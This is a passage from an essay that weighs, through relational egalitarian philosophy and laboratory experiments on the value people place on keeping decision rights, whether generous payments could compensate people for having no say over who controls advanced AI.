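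Removing the power that republicans worry about can still leave some people inferior in status to others. Suppose courts prevent the controller from cutting off anyone's payments or access, but only descendants of its directors may become directors, and custom requires everyone else to defer to them. Recipients would have little to fear from the directors but would still rank below them.

A judge has great power over the people in her court, but if she uses it only for the public purposes that justify her position, Kolodny thinks they are subject to the position and not to her. Pettit thinks it matters what a powerful person could do, while Kolodny thinks good conduct in the actual world can be enough. But a director who controls AI and treats people well because it pleases him would not meet Kolodny's standard, because he is still using his position for personal reasons.

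### Recipients who never meet the controller

A recipient might go through life without meeting a director, receiving an order or having to show anyone respect. She might be better off in authority and regard than most employees today, whose bosses can tell them what to do for most of their waking hours. She would also be the equal of nearly everyone she met.

Power would remain unequal even if everyone became rich. Kolodny counts the power to withhold goods from someone or to shape her surroundings as part of this inequality, even if she has no contact with whoever holds that power and doesn't know about it. In a passage that Valliere quotes in *Hierarchy and Anarchy*, Kolodny argues that people who discovered a hidden hierarchy would also complain about the time before they found out. *Automatic Authorities* (2024), a paper about power exercised through AI, also holds that A's power over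 B makes their relation unequal "irrespective of whether A treats B well or poorly".

Kolodny thinks only people can outrank people, so it matters who makes the controller's decisions. If nine directors decide everything, a recipient ranks below each of them, much as a slave owned by a family ranks below each member. If a million shareholders decide by majority vote, each of them outranks her only slightly, although together they can do as much to her as the directors could. Anyone who finds both arrangements equally objectionable is probably worried about domination rather than rank.

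*Democracy and Social Equality* argues that political inequality goes together with social inequality only in some circumstances, and that unequal power is wrong mainly for other reasons. This seems right about the recipient's dealings with her neighbours, which the directors may never affect. It seems less convincing when she wants something that only the directors can allow, such as using AI to design a new city. She has to petition them, and they can refuse without giving a reason. By Anderson's test they aren't treating her as an equal, however rarely this happens.

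### Living on payments for good

Anderson called unemployment insurance "a poor substitute for work" because she sees taking part in production as central to living as an equal. Her argument for decent wages depends on people needing one another. Executives couldn't make so many lucrative deals if they had to answer their own telephones, so they owe part of their productivity to the people who answer calls for them. In Restrepo's model, this mutual need almost disappears as machines take over the work that growth depends on. People who receive a share of what the AI's controller produces could then hardly say they had earned it by contributing.

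Her discussion of disability is a better basis for their claim. She thinks people with disabilities are entitled to support as equal citizens, not as objects of pity. Deaf people, she writes, don't want to depend on "the condescending benevolence of kindly patrons". Someone who receives the $2 million by right, under a law that she had a say in making, claims it as an equal. If the same money is a gift from the machines' owners, as under the philanthropy that Trammell and Ho describe, she depends on a patron.

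Unemployment might also carry less stigma when hardly anyone has a job. The owners wouldn't necessarily be working either, and Anderson observes that even today the biggest fortunes go to people who own the means of production. She also counts raising children and caring for the sick as productive work, and many people would presumably keep doing both.

But Anderson also thinks equals need access to the means of production. A recipient who wanted to start a laboratory would need AI, and whoever controls it decides who may use it. A right to the money and the freedom to use AI for their own projects may matter more to recipients' standing than jobs do.

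### A lasting lead and a temporary one

Kolodny finds inequality less objectionable when it is limited in time. Flight attendants, for example, give passengers orders, but only until everyone leaves the plane. By this reasoning, a five-year lead in AI would be less objectionable than a caste system if it ended on a date the leader couldn't change. A date the leader could postpone would do little to limit the inequality.

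If one country had a permanent lead in AI, children elsewhere would be born into a lower rank. Anderson's egalitarians reject this kind of inherited status. Her guarantee also covers a whole life, so an equal chance to win the race for AI wouldn't justify permanent inferiority afterwards.

Rotating the directors would prevent a hereditary class but wouldn't make people equals. If a lottery picked nine new directors every year from eight billion people, everyone would have the same chance of being picked, about one in 900 million a year. Kolodny doesn't think an equal chance of ending up on top removes the inequality, but he thinks being free to leave the relation helps.

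### Would it be better to be poorer and equal?

The levelling-down objection, which Crisp raised against equality of welfare, is also a problem for equality of standing. Suppose destroying the controller's data centres would leave everyone with $50,000 a year and an equal vote. A relational egalitarian seems to have a reason to destroy them, even though everyone would lose $1.95 million a year.

She can reply that if people could govern the AI together and keep the $2 million, nobody would need to destroy anything. She has to choose between equality and wealth only if sharing control would itself make everyone poorer. Even then, the recipients would benefit from no longer ranking below anyone. The objection depends on the assumption that equality benefits nobody, which she denies.

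Anderson's theory also limits how far levelling down could go. People need food, shelter, medical care and education to function as equals, so she has no reason to prefer a society that is equal but too poor to provide them. In many countries $50,000 a year would pay for all of these, and there, by her theory, the poorer society is more just. But that society might have worse medicine, and someone whose child died for lack of a treatment could reasonably think it had given up too much.

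Another of Kolodny's workplace cases suggests that levelling down is sometimes right. Two equally deserving workers both want overtime, and their boss can give out up to four hours of it. He might give neither of them any, or give two hours to one and none to the other. The second choice is better for one worker and no worse for the other, but Kolodny finds it, if anything, more objectionable. A driver who picks up one hitchhiker and not another does nothing wrong, so the complaint seems to depend on the boss's position. Similarly, people might object more to a controller that gave a luxury only to its friends than to one that gave it to nobody.

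The overtime case is good evidence that equal standing matters, but it doesn't show how much, because two hours of overtime is a small benefit. If the boss could save only one of the two workers' lives, few people would want him to let both die.

Kolodny treats inferiority as an objection that other reasons can outweigh. Anderson is stricter, and thinks a contract that irrevocably gives up someone's fundamental freedoms is void even if the person wants it, because her consent doesn't release others from their duty to treat her as an equal. If having a say over AI is one of these freedoms, nobody could validly sell it forever, even for $2 million a year. This would be hard on someone who now lives on $1,000 a year, but it wouldn't rule out a deal she could later cancel.

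### Hierarchies that people already accept

Unequal control over AI may be objectionable even if the steep hierarchies of ordinary life are acceptable. Most adults obey a boss at work and officials elsewhere, and few of them call this an injustice. Kolodny argues that certain conditions, which he calls tempering factors, make a hierarchy less objectionable. Most ordinary hierarchies meet at least some of these conditions, but a hierarchy with a controller of AI at the top might meet none.

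| Condition | Everyday example | Could a controller of AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The encounter is a one-off | Strangers bargaining at a market | No, while people depend on its payments or its AI |
| It is limited in time and place | A flight attendant and a passenger | Only if its lead ends on a date it can't change |
| It is limited in scope | A teacher who can set only schoolwork | Partly, if it gives no orders and never uses payments to reward or punish |
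| Leaving is easy | A worker with other job offers | Only if people can turn to a rival or live well without it |
| A more equal body can overrule it | A company under democratic law | Yes for such a company, but not for a controller above every state |
| The people are equals in some other relation | A teacher and a student who are both citizens | Yes for directors and recipients who are equal citizens of one democracy |

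A state meets hardly any of these conditions. People deal with it all their lives, it can command almost anything, it is hard to leave, and there is usually no higher body to appeal to. Kolodny therefore sets further conditions for the state, and a controller with similar power would have to meet them too.

To be justified, the controller's position must serve the public at least as well as any alternative, and better than any alternative without a similar inequality. "We built it first" doesn't count, because that is a reason for the builders, not the public. Herd's argument that spreading powerful AI would be catastrophic is the right kind of reason. But even if he is correct, his argument would no longer justify the controller's position once there was a safe way to share control.

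Kolodny also requires officials to use no more discretion than their task needs. An AI system could help by applying one published rule to billions of payments without favouring anyone's relatives. It could do little to limit discretion in decisions such as whether to settle Mars, where someone has to choose the goal before there is a rule to apply.

Finally, everyone subject to the power must have an equal opportunity to influence it. According to Wilson's (2024) review of *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny holds that the people must be able to choose their highest officials, overrule them and give them instructions that the officials follow. The recipients in the $2 million scenario can do none of these things. An elected government in charge of AI could meet the condition for its own citizens, but not for foreigners. Wilson thinks the condition calls for measures such as short terms of office,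 so many existing democracies may only partly meet it.

Wilson also describes a gap in the argument, which Kolodny acknowledges. A state might avoid objectionable hierarchy by giving everyone equal consideration without giving them a vote. A controller could then try to meet this standard through impartial rules, narrow powers and a fixed end to its lead. On Kolodny's theory, unlike Pettit's, self-imposed limits would count for as long as the controller kept to them.

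## Experiments that measure what people pay to keep control

The philosophers' dispute depends partly on how much people mind having someone else decide for them. Economists have tried to measure this in experiments with real money by estimating the control premium, the amount people will pay to keep control.

### Why the premium is hard to measure

In 1998 the drug companies Glaxo Wellcome and SmithKline Beecham abandoned what would then have been the largest merger in history because their top executives couldn't agree on who would decide what in the new company. The companies merged two years later, after SmithKline's chief executive retired. The executives may have valued control for its own sake, but each may also have believed that he would run the company better or earn more by staying in charge.

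Economists distinguish between the instrumental and the intrinsic value of a decision right. The instrumental value comes from the results a person expects to get by deciding, and the intrinsic value is whatever remains. Data from ordinary life rarely separate the two. Entrepreneurs and scientists, for example, often accept lower pay in return for independence, but the pay they give up also reflects anything else researchers fail to measure, such as a founder's hope of getting rich later. Surveys have a similar weakness, because people who say they value control are probably thinking of what it gets them.

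Laboratory studies have found signs that people value control for its own sake. Ernst Fehr, Holger Herz and Tom Wilkening (2013) had participants choose whether to hand a decision to a partner, and many kept it even when the partner's interests were close to their own. In a study by Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), participants chose whether their pay would depend on their own quiz answer or a partner's being correct, and they chose their own too often. Such results are hard to interpret without knowing what participants expected. Someone who keeps a decision may think her partner will be lazy, or may not want to take a risk on a stranger. Likewise, we can't tell whether someone chose her own answers too often unless we know how likely she thought each answer was to be right.

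### The delegation game

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, found a way to separate the two values. They paired participants as a principal, who starts with the right to run a project, and an agent, who may take it over. Each round of their game has three steps:

1. Both players privately choose one of two versions of the project. In most rounds, the principal earns more from one version and the agent from the other.
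2. Both privately choose an effort level from 0 to 100, which is the percentage chance that the project succeeds if they end up running it. Effort costs money, but only the person who runs the project pays for it.
3. The principal states the minimum effort she requires from the agent. If the agent has chosen at least that much, he runs the project his way. Otherwise she runs it her way.

The third step removes the need to know what the principal expects of the agent. Whether she expects the agent to be lazy or hard-working, her best strategy is to set the minimum at the point where she would be equally happy to keep the project or delegate it. With a higher minimum, she would sometimes keep a project she would rather have delegated, and with a lower one she would sometimes delegate a project she would rather have kept.

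If each experimental point counts as a dollar, a successful project in one of the ten rounds pays the principal $180 for her preferred version and $140 for the agent's. A failed project pays her $100. An effort of *e* costs *e*²/100 dollars. Suppose she chooses an effort of 40, which costs $16, and requires at least 60 from the agent.

If she keeps control, she has a 40% chance of $164 and a 60% chance of $84. Bartling and his colleagues call this the *control lottery*. If an agent exactly meets her minimum and chooses his own version, she has a 60% chance of $140 and a 40% chance of $100, and she pays nothing for effort. This is the *delegation lottery*. By setting her minimum at 60, she shows that she is indifferent between the two lotteries.

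### Valuing the lotteries outside the game

In the second part of the experiment, principals see the same lotteries without any mention of projects, agents or delegation. For each, they state a *certainty equivalent*, the smallest sure payment they would accept instead of playing the lottery. The computer then draws a sum at random. If the sum is at least as large as the stated amount, the principal receives it; otherwise she plays the lottery. This gives her no reason to misstate her true value.

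Each lottery also pays another participant what the agent would have earned, so a principal who cares about other people's pay can take it into account in both parts. Her dislike of risk affects both parts too. The main difference is that in the second part she has no decision right to keep or lose. Bartling and colleagues (2013), in the working-paper version, express the idea as an equation:

certainty equivalent of the control lottery + intrinsic value of the decision right = certainty equivalent of the delegation lottery

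Suppose the principal in the example cares only about average winnings, so her certainty equivalents equal the averages. The control lottery is then worth $116 to her and the delegation lottery $124. She was indifferent between them in the game, so keeping the decision right must have been worth another $8 to her, a control premium of about 7% of the control lottery's value. If she had put no value on control for its own sake, she would have set her minimum at 40, where both lotteries are worth $116.

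### The size of the premium

On average, principals valued the delegation lotteries 16.7% more than the control lotteries. The figure is the same in the 2013 working paper and in the original data that a later team used for comparison. In the example above, a principal would show a premium that large by requiring an effort of about 88 from the agent, although she would choose only 40 herself.

Most principals had a positive premium, and those with a large one in one round tended to have a large one in others, so it seems to reflect a fairly stable preference. Bartling and his colleagues used ten sets of payoffs, and the average premium was positive in all of them. In five rounds, they doubled the payoffs used in the other five. People gave up more money when the stakes were higher, so they weren't just paying a small fixed amount to stay in control.

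The premium was also larger when the agent's interests were closer to the principal's. If people wanted control mainly to protect themselves from someone with different aims, the premium should have been smaller in those cases. Taken at face value, the result suggests that people would pay for control even if an AI controller's aims were much the same as theirs.

But this pattern may have a simpler explanation, which is that principals follow a rule of thumb and require as much effort from the agent as they would make themselves. In another round, both versions of the project pay each player $260 if it succeeds, so the players have nothing to disagree about. A principal who cares only about average winnings would choose an effort of 80, which costs $64 and leaves her with an average of $164. She doesn't pay for the agent's effort, so she should let him take over if he chooses at least 40.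 If she follows the rule and requires 80, the delegation lottery is worth $228, which makes her premium look like 39%. In the earlier example, the same rule gives a minimum of 40 and a premium of zero.

The rule could therefore make the premium seem to grow as interests align, even among people who don't value control. It can't easily explain the whole result, since principals also showed a premium in rounds where the rule predicts none. So the finding that a premium exists is more trustworthy than the finding that it grows when interests align.

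### The replication, and control shared by two people

Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020) repeated the experiment in Cologne with the original software and instructions, and their paper has the same main title, *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*. The 60 people who played as individual principals had an average premium of 17.0%. Chance could easily explain the difference from the original 16.7%, and the premium was again reliably above zero in all ten rounds.

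Another 60 people played as principals in teams of two. Teammates could discuss each decision in an online chat and had to agree on it. Buffat and his colleagues expected teams to care less about holding the decision right, because earlier research had found that groups focus more on results. But the teams' average premium was 17.6%, almost the same as for individuals.

The average premium was much higher in teams where at least one of the two members said after the experiment that they had felt excluded from the team's decisions or had given up at some point. It was 38.7% in these nine teams and 8.6% in the other 21.

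This may be relevant to proposals for governing AI collectively, since nobody would decide alone. People who are comfortable sharing a decision may mind less about handing it to someone else. However, nine teams is a small number, and Buffat and colleagues (2023) call this part of their analysis exploratory in the published version. They didn't assign teams to get on well or badly, so stubbornness may have caused both the quarrels and the high premiums. Each member also had a veto, which is far more influence than one voter has among millions.

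### People who pay not to choose

In the Bartling game, the person in charge also affects what someone else earns, so some of the premium may come from enjoying power over another person. *Choosing (not) to choose* (Freundt, Herz and Kopp, 2026) removes this motive by studying decisions that affect only the participant's own money.

Their method is also simpler. Lottery A always offers a 25% chance of 600 points and a 75% chance of 1,600 points. Lottery B offers equal chances of 600 points and a larger prize. Each participant chooses between the lotteries ten times while a computer adjusts the larger prize to find the size at which she likes both equally. At that size, her results shouldn't depend on who chooses between them.

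She then makes ten more choices. In each, she can pick a lottery herself at a given price or let an anonymous participant pick for her. The price can be negative, meaning she receives a bonus for picking. The other participant earns a fixed sum and so has no reason to favour either lottery. If she cared only about outcomes, she would never pay to pick and would accept any bonus for doing so.

Freundt and her colleagues ran the experiment online with 1,422 people, and later with a smaller group of students in a laboratory at the University of Fribourg.

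| | Online participants | Students in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay to choose | 53.8% | 45.5% |
| Would pay nothing either way | 19.1% | 31.7% |
| Would pay *not* to choose | 27.1% | 22.8% |
| Average payment to choose | 67 points | 43 points |
| Median payment to choose | 12 points | 0 points |

Lottery A pays 1,350 points on average, so the online average of 67 points is 5% of the decision's value. That is less than a third of the premium in the Bartling game, though the two experiments measure somewhat different things. The online average also combines two opposing groups. People who wanted to choose would give up 14% of the decision's value on average, while those who wanted someone else to choose would give up 9%. The median of 12 points is less than 1%, so a typical participant cared very little who chose.

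The minority who would pay not to choose is too large to dismiss as careless clicking, since it was still 21.8% among the participants whose answers were most consistent. An earlier version of the study, *Intrinsic Preferences for Choice Autonomy* (Freundt, Herz and Kopp, 2023), compares this minority with the 29% of participants in an experiment by Agranov and Ortoleva (2017) who paid to let a coin toss choose between two lotteries. When Freundt and her colleagues replaced the anonymous participant with a coin, the average payment to keep the choice fell by half but remained above zero. People may therefore dislike having another person choose for them or dislike leaving things to chance, and the experiment can't fully separate the two.

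Participants seem to have been indifferent between the lotteries, which matters because a preference would have given choosing some instrumental value. Among 743 people who kept the choice and then made it, 49.3% picked lottery A and 50.7% picked lottery B. People with different favourites could also produce an even split, but the size of B's prize didn't predict their choices either. The researchers excluded 370 people because they couldn't find a point of indifference for them, so the percentages describe only those for whom the method worked.

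Personal characteristics explained little of the variation. Men, and people who said they were willing to take risks, would pay somewhat more to choose. Self-reported trust in others made no difference, nor did scores on standard psychological scales for feeling in control of one's life. The 2023 version also reports similar preferences among people of different ages and incomes. These data therefore show no sign that better-off people care more about choosing for themselves, although incomes in the sample were far below $2 million a year.

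### Differences between countries

Most early experiments used students in rich countries, so the premium might have been specific to that group. *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy* (Freundt and Herz, 2025) measured the preference for choosing in large samples of the general population in nine countries. It found that the preference was widespread but varied greatly in strength between countries. Within countries, people who placed more value on self-reliance and personal identity had a stronger preference for choosing.

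Differences between countries were related to *power distance*, which is how much people in a society accept that power is unequally spread. They weren't related to measures of individualism, which is surprising given the link with self-reliance within each country. They also helped predict how much companies in each country let lower-level managers make decisions. With only nine countries, one or two unusual cases could produce or hide a relationship, and Freundt and Herz call the evidence suggestive.

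If the differences are real, the same AI controller would impose a larger loss in some societies than in others. But people who have lived under steep hierarchies may have learned not to want choices they never had, and an AI controller that lasted for generations might weaken the preference for control in the same way. A low premium measured after fifty years under a controller would then be poor evidence that people had lost nothing.

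### From a single choice to a whole life

These results count against the theory that people care only about outcomes. They are much weaker evidence about how much money would compensate people for a lifetime without a say over AI.

Suppose the percentages did apply to lifetime income. Someone with $200,000 a year and a say in how AI is used would give up her say for about $233,000 a year at the 16.7% premium, or $210,000 at the online study's 5%. Even at the quarrelling teams' 38.7%, she would accept about $277,000. An offer of $2 million would be more than eight times the $233,000. On the logarithmic welfare curve, a 16.7% premium means that *s*, the welfare a person gets from having a say, is about 0.15, while going from $200,000 to $2 million adds 2.3.

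This calculation, which a defender of the $2 million scenario could use, treats a controller's power over everything AI does as a single decision right. A controller might affect a person's medical care, her children's education, what she reads and where she can live. If she needed 16.7% more income to give up control of each such area, and the increases compounded, fifteen areas would require a tenfold rise, which is the whole gain from $200,000 to $2 million. Nobody has tested whether the increases compound in this way. The total might grow more slowly, because people may not want to make every decision themselves, or faster, because losing the last few choices may be worse than losing the first few.

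The sums were also small. Online participants in the 2026 study earned about £2 from their choices and paid less than seven pence on average to keep control. People might pay pennies for control but not a year's income, or they might care far more about control over decisions that shape their lives than over a game. Bartling and his colleagues found that the premium kept pace with payoffs, which suggests that it doesn't disappear as stakes grow, but they only doubled the stakes. The Fribourg students played for higher stakes than the online participants and paid about 3% of the decision's value on average, compared with 5% online, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

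The participants also kept much of their control even when they delegated. They decided whether to hand over a choice and on what terms, and they knew in advance the few things the other person could do with it. The sessions in Cologne lasted about two hours, after which nobody had any power over anyone else. Recipients in the $2 million scenario don't decide whether to delegate to the controller and can't take back control of their decisions. An experiment closer to their situation would give someone else the power to change a participant's options at will for months, and measure how much the participant would pay to end that power even if it were never used.

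Participants in these experiments decided about their own earnings and sometimes a partner's, whereas much of what a controller of AI would decide concerns the public, such as whether to settle Mars or which weapons to build. A person might be willing to let someone else choose her lottery and still object to having no vote on a war. The reverse is also possible, since many people insist on making their own private choices but don't bother to vote.

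The minority who would pay not to choose lends some support to the case for a controller, since they might welcome having fewer decisions to make. But if everyone has a say over AI, they can still leave decisions to someone they trust, and can change their minds later. The larger group who would pay to choose couldn't buy that choice if only the controller had a say.

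## Experiments on why people want control

A control premium shows that people will pay to keep a decision, but it doesn't show why. Some may dislike being subject to another person's will, as Pettit's theory predicts. Others may just enjoy doing things themselves. A kind controller could satisfy them by leaving them plenty to do, and losing that work to a machine that nobody controlled would frustrate them as much as losing it to a human master. Still others may enjoy deciding for other people, so they would like to be the controller. Only the dislike of being subject to someone would support the view that a controller harms people just by having power over them.

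Bartling and his colleagues acknowledged that their delegation game couldn't separate these motives. Two later teams tried to do so and reached conflicting conclusions.

### An auction for the right to choose

Neri and Rommeswinkel (2018), in *Decision Rights*, describe an auction with 244 students in Cologne. Half of them bid for the right to choose between two cards, and each bidder had a partner who would choose if he lost. In a typical round, one card was worth 75 points to the bidder and the other 25. The same was true for the partner, but chance determined separately for each of them which card was the better one. A round had three steps:

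1. The bidder named the most he would pay for the right to choose, before learning which card was better for him.
2. A computer drew a price at random. If the price was no higher than his bid, he paid it and got the right. Otherwise his partner got the right and nobody paid.
3. Both learned which card was better for themselves but not for the other person, and whoever had the right picked a card.

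A bidder who won could be sure of 75 points, minus the price. If his partner won, she would pick the card that suited her, which gave him an even chance of 75 or 25. Someone who cares only about average winnings should therefore bid 25 points. A cautious person should bid more, so a questionnaire about similar lotteries measured each participant's caution. On average, participants bid about 10 points more than their attitude to risk could explain, or 20% of the 50-point difference between the cards.

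To explain the extra 10 points, Neri and Rommeswinkel distinguish three things a person might care about. She has *freedom* when her own preferences determine her outcome, and *power* when her preferences determine someone else's outcome. She suffers *interference* when someone else's preferences determine hers. In its simplest form, their measure of interference is

I = Σ p(o, t) × log₂ [ p(o | t) / p(o) ]

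where t is the partner's preference, o is the bidder's outcome, and the sum covers every combination of the two. The fraction compares how likely an outcome is once we know what the partner prefers with how likely it was before we knew. If the partner picks, each card starts with a 50% chance, which rises to 100% for the card she prefers. The logarithm of 100%/50% is 1, so interference is 1. If the bidder picks, his partner's preference makes no difference and interference is 0. A bid of 40 wins 40% of the time, so it leaves interference at 0.6. Someone who dislikes interference will bid more to reduce it.

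To test for a love of power, Neri and Rommeswinkel fixed the partner's pay at 70 points in half the rounds if the bidder won. Winning these rounds gave the bidder no power over the partner, but bids were about the same as in the other rounds. To test for a love of freedom, they offered some bidders only the better card if they won. Winning left these bidders nothing to choose, but it still prevented the partner from choosing for them. They overbid by about as much as the bidders who could choose between two cards.

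Neri and Rommeswinkel concluded that people pay mainly to avoid interference. When they compared models, this motive best explained the bids of 56% of participants in the two-card auctions and 77% in the one-card auction. Most of the others bid as if they cared only about money and risk.

Both percentages should be treated with some caution. Winning a two-card auction both brings freedom and removes interference, so the 56% could just as well be people who value freedom. For the one-card auction, the model included no motive except aversion to interference, so anyone who overbid for another reason could look averse to it. That analysis also included only 22 bidders. The test for power was weak too. A winning bidder could affect his partner's pay, but he couldn't choose to help or hurt her because he didn't know which card she wanted.

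### The delegation game with bots

In *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) had students in France and Japan play the Bartling game, in which a principal decides how much effort an agent must make before she lets him run a project. They varied who the agent was. Some principals faced a person, and others faced a computer program that always picked the version of the project that was better for the agent and set its effort at random. A third group faced a program that made the decisions while a human partner, who had no say, received the agent's pay.

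A principal who faces only a bot can't be avoiding another person's interference, and has no power over anyone. If she still pays to keep control, Ferreira and his colleagues attribute this to *self-reliance*, the desire to carry out one's own decision. When a person's pay also depends on the result, she may want power as well. When a person is the agent, she may also want independence from his decisions. Ferreira and his colleagues could therefore estimate each motive by subtraction:

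- self-reliance = premium with a bot alone
- power = premium with a bot and a passive person − premium with a bot alone
- independence = premium with a human agent − premium with a bot and a passive person

The average premiums, in points, were as follows:

| Who would take over the project | France | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| A human agent | 41.3 | 19.3 |
| A bot, with a passive person receiving the agent's pay | 42.4 | 31.4 |
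| A bot alone | 36.5 | 40.9 |

In France, power added about 6 points to the premium and independence took away 1, but chance could explain both differences. In Japan, the estimates were about −9 points for power and −12 for independence. Japanese students paid about twice as much to keep control from a bot as from a person, the opposite of what we would expect if they disliked being subject to other people. But the evidence for these negative effects is weak. Self-reliance was the only clearly positive motive in either country.

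The comparisons use 274 principals, with 41 to 58 for each kind of agent in each country. With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a modest desire for independence, so not finding one is better evidence that this desire isn't the main motive than that it doesn't exist.

### Why the two studies disagree

| | Neri and Rommeswinkel | Ferreira and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What people paid to keep | The right to pick a card | The right to run a project |
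| When they made their own choice | After winning the right | Before knowing who would have the right |
| Who would decide otherwise | Always a person | A person or a bot |
| Did anyone pay when they had nothing to choose? | Yes, in the one-card auction | No such condition |
| Main motive found | Avoiding interference | Self-reliance |

Ferreira and colleagues suggest that timing could explain the conflict. Their principals had already chosen a version of the project and an effort level when they set the terms for handing it over, so an agent who took over would set aside a plan they had made. Neri and Rommeswinkel's bidders didn't yet know which card they wanted, so they had no plan for anyone to replace. A person may be so attached to a decision she has already made that she hardly cares who replaces it. If that is right, people who have spent years planning a town or a research programme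 would resent an AI system that replaced their plans, even if no human had power over them.

The conflict may also come from how each team interprets what it can't otherwise explain. Neri and Rommeswinkel removed freedom and power from some of their auctions, but every auction still involved a partner. They measured interference only by comparing the auction with the lottery questionnaire, and they acknowledge that any other difference between the two tasks could affect the estimate. Ferreira and his colleagues removed the human agent but kept the principal's own project, and they counted whatever premium remained as self-reliance. If principals followed the rule of thumb of requiring as much effort from the agent as they would make themselves, they would seem to pay for control even against a bot, and Ferreira and his colleagues would count this as self-reliance too.

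Ferreira and his colleagues tried to guard against such explanations by controlling for differences in cognitive ability, loss aversion and the illusion that one can influence chance. Further sessions suggested that a dislike of randomness wasn't responsible either. Neri and Rommeswinkel think their result is unlikely to be an artefact, because people also overpaid for control in games with quite different rules.

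Running the one-card auction with a bot as the partner could test whether either team has found the right motive. The bidder would have nothing to choose, and no person would choose for him. If people still bid about 10 points too much, neither a dislike of interference nor a wish to carry out their own decisions would explain the overbidding. If the overbidding disappeared, Neri and Rommeswinkel's explanation would look much stronger.

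### Refusing help that does no harm

In both games, losing control can change what a person gets. *Don't Patronize Me! An Experiment on Preferences for Authorship* (Lübbecke and Schnedler, 2019) removed this possibility. Students in Paderborn first solved a logic puzzle that looked harder than it was. Another participant, the helper, could then pay to replace a student's answer with the correct one, without knowing whether the student had already found it. The student and the helper both earned a bonus if the answer was right, so the helper had no reason to harm the student.

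The student could pay 10 cents to have her own answer count instead of the helper's. She chose whether to pay after learning whether her answer was correct but before learning whether the helper had stepped in, and her choice took effect only if he had. A student who knew she was right had nothing to gain by paying, because the helper's answer was the same as hers and earned the same bonus.

Of the 225 students who had solved the puzzle, 49 (22%) paid anyway. To see how many might have done so by mistake, Lübbecke and Schnedler also gave some participants a pointless option to pay 10 cents for the same money in the same coins, and only about 3.5% took it. In the later sessions, students who rejected the help said they would pay €2.10 on average to do so, about a quarter of the €8 bonus.

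What the helper would find out made a difference:

| What the helper would learn | Students who rejected help |
|---|---|
| Only whether the student had rejected the help | 24% |
| That, and whether her answer was right | 26% |
| Only whether her answer was right | 14% |

Students rejected the help just as often when the helper would learn that they were right anyway, so they don't seem to have rejected it to prove that they were clever. Fewer rejected it when he would never know that they had, which suggests that some wanted him to know. This fits the relational egalitarians' concern with how people stand towards each other. Lübbecke and Schnedler think that the 14% who rejected the help even when he wouldn't know wanted their success to be their own doing. That motive is closer to self-reliance than to a dislike of domination.

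The 14% may be too high, because 10 of the 77 students who knew their answer was wrong also paid to have it count, which put their bonus at risk. A few may have cared that much about authorship, but others had probably misunderstood the choice. In that case, mistakes were more common than the coin question suggests. The drop from 26% to 14% is also barely large enough to be unlikely by chance.

The helper is like a kindly master in some ways: he wants what the student wants, and she loses nothing by accepting his help. Nearly four-fifths of the students who had solved the puzzle were content to let him help. A defender of the $2 million scenario could find some support in this result, though accepting one answer to a puzzle commits a student to very little.

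Meemann (2023), in *On the economic value of decision rights*, tested directly whether people dislike paternalism. She found pairs of lotteries that each participant liked equally, then asked what they would pay to choose between the two. Otherwise, either chance or another person would choose, depending on the group. People who wanted to determine their own outcomes placed more value on the right to choose, while aversion to paternalism had no significant effect. This doesn't contradict Lübbecke and Schnedler, because an average could easily hide a minority of a fifth.

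Meemann also found that people cared about keeping others from deciding when they stood to lose money, but not when they stood to gain it. People might therefore accept a controller that only hands out money and object much more to one that can take it back. The controller in the $2 million scenario can do both. The payments would be gains at first, but after relying on them for a few years, recipients might see any cut as a loss.

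### Who interferes with whom

If people rarely enjoyed power for its own sake, someone who controlled AI might be less inclined to use that power. Participants' auction bids and delegation decisions gave little sign that they loved power. Neri and Rommeswinkel suspect that people who seek power in politics may want the status it brings rather than the power itself. But they also cite a 2016 experiment by Ertac and colleagues in which participants paid to make decisions for others, though less than they paid to decide for themselves.

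People also interfere because they think they know best. In *Groups Are More Libertarian than Individuals* (Doerrenberg, Feldhaus and colleagues, 2026), participants could remove options from a stranger's menu. One menu traded money today for more money in six months, with options ranging from €5 today and €1 in six months to nothing today and €15 in six months. The other divided money between the stranger and an organisation that funds projects to cut carbon emissions. Participants earned the same amount whatever they did, and could advise against an option without removing it.

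Individuals restricted the stranger's choice 51% of the time. Pairs, who had to agree after an online chat, restricted it only 26% of the time, even though just as many of their members would have intervened alone. Persuasion probably wasn't the reason, because even the first proposals in the chats contained fewer restrictions. In follow-up experiments, people who liked to intervene were less willing to make another decision if they had to share it with others, and individuals intervened less when they had to announce their decisions publicly.

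This suggests that a board of directors would restrict people less than a single ruler would, especially if it had to publish its decisions. But the evidence comes from pairs of strangers with nothing at stake, and directors who had worked together for years might be less embarrassed to propose a restriction. If the board did interfere less, Carter would count its subjects as freer, but Pettit would not as long as the board could still restrict them whenever it liked.

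### Handing decisions to an AI system

If people mainly dislike being subject to other people, they should be more willing to hand decisions to a machine. *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) reports two laboratory experiments, one on hiring and one on forecasting, in which each participant could delegate to an AI agent and, separately, to a human agent. Participants delegated too little to both, even when they knew the agents performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human.

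Participants' reluctance to use either agent is consistent with a desire for self-reliance. Their preference for the AI is consistent with a dislike of being subject to people, but it could also mean that they expected the AI to be more accurate or less biased than a person. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf conclude that apparent distrust of AI may largely be a general wish to make one's own decisions.

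Other research on AI also suggests that people value self-reliance. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) compares AI systems that advise people in a negotiation with systems that negotiate for them. Users who preferred an adviser liked staying "in control", while those who preferred a delegate liked having less to think about. The evidence is only suggestive, but some people seem willing to do more mental work, and forgo some money, to keep the final decision. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey on everyday life and work, found that people value doing some activities themselves, regardless of the result. They may welcome an AI that does the tedious parts of a task and leaves them the parts they enjoy.

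People can want to give up unpleasant decisions. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) asked participants to choose between two real donations: a mosquito net to protect one child, or vitamin A supplements for seven children. Participants could also leave the choice to another participant or, in other groups, to an AI. Across two experiments with 5,639 people, participants delegated significantly more often when the delegate was an AI. They seem to have done so partly to avoid responsibility. They also rated the AI's moral abilities more highly when they could delegate to it, as if to justify doing so.

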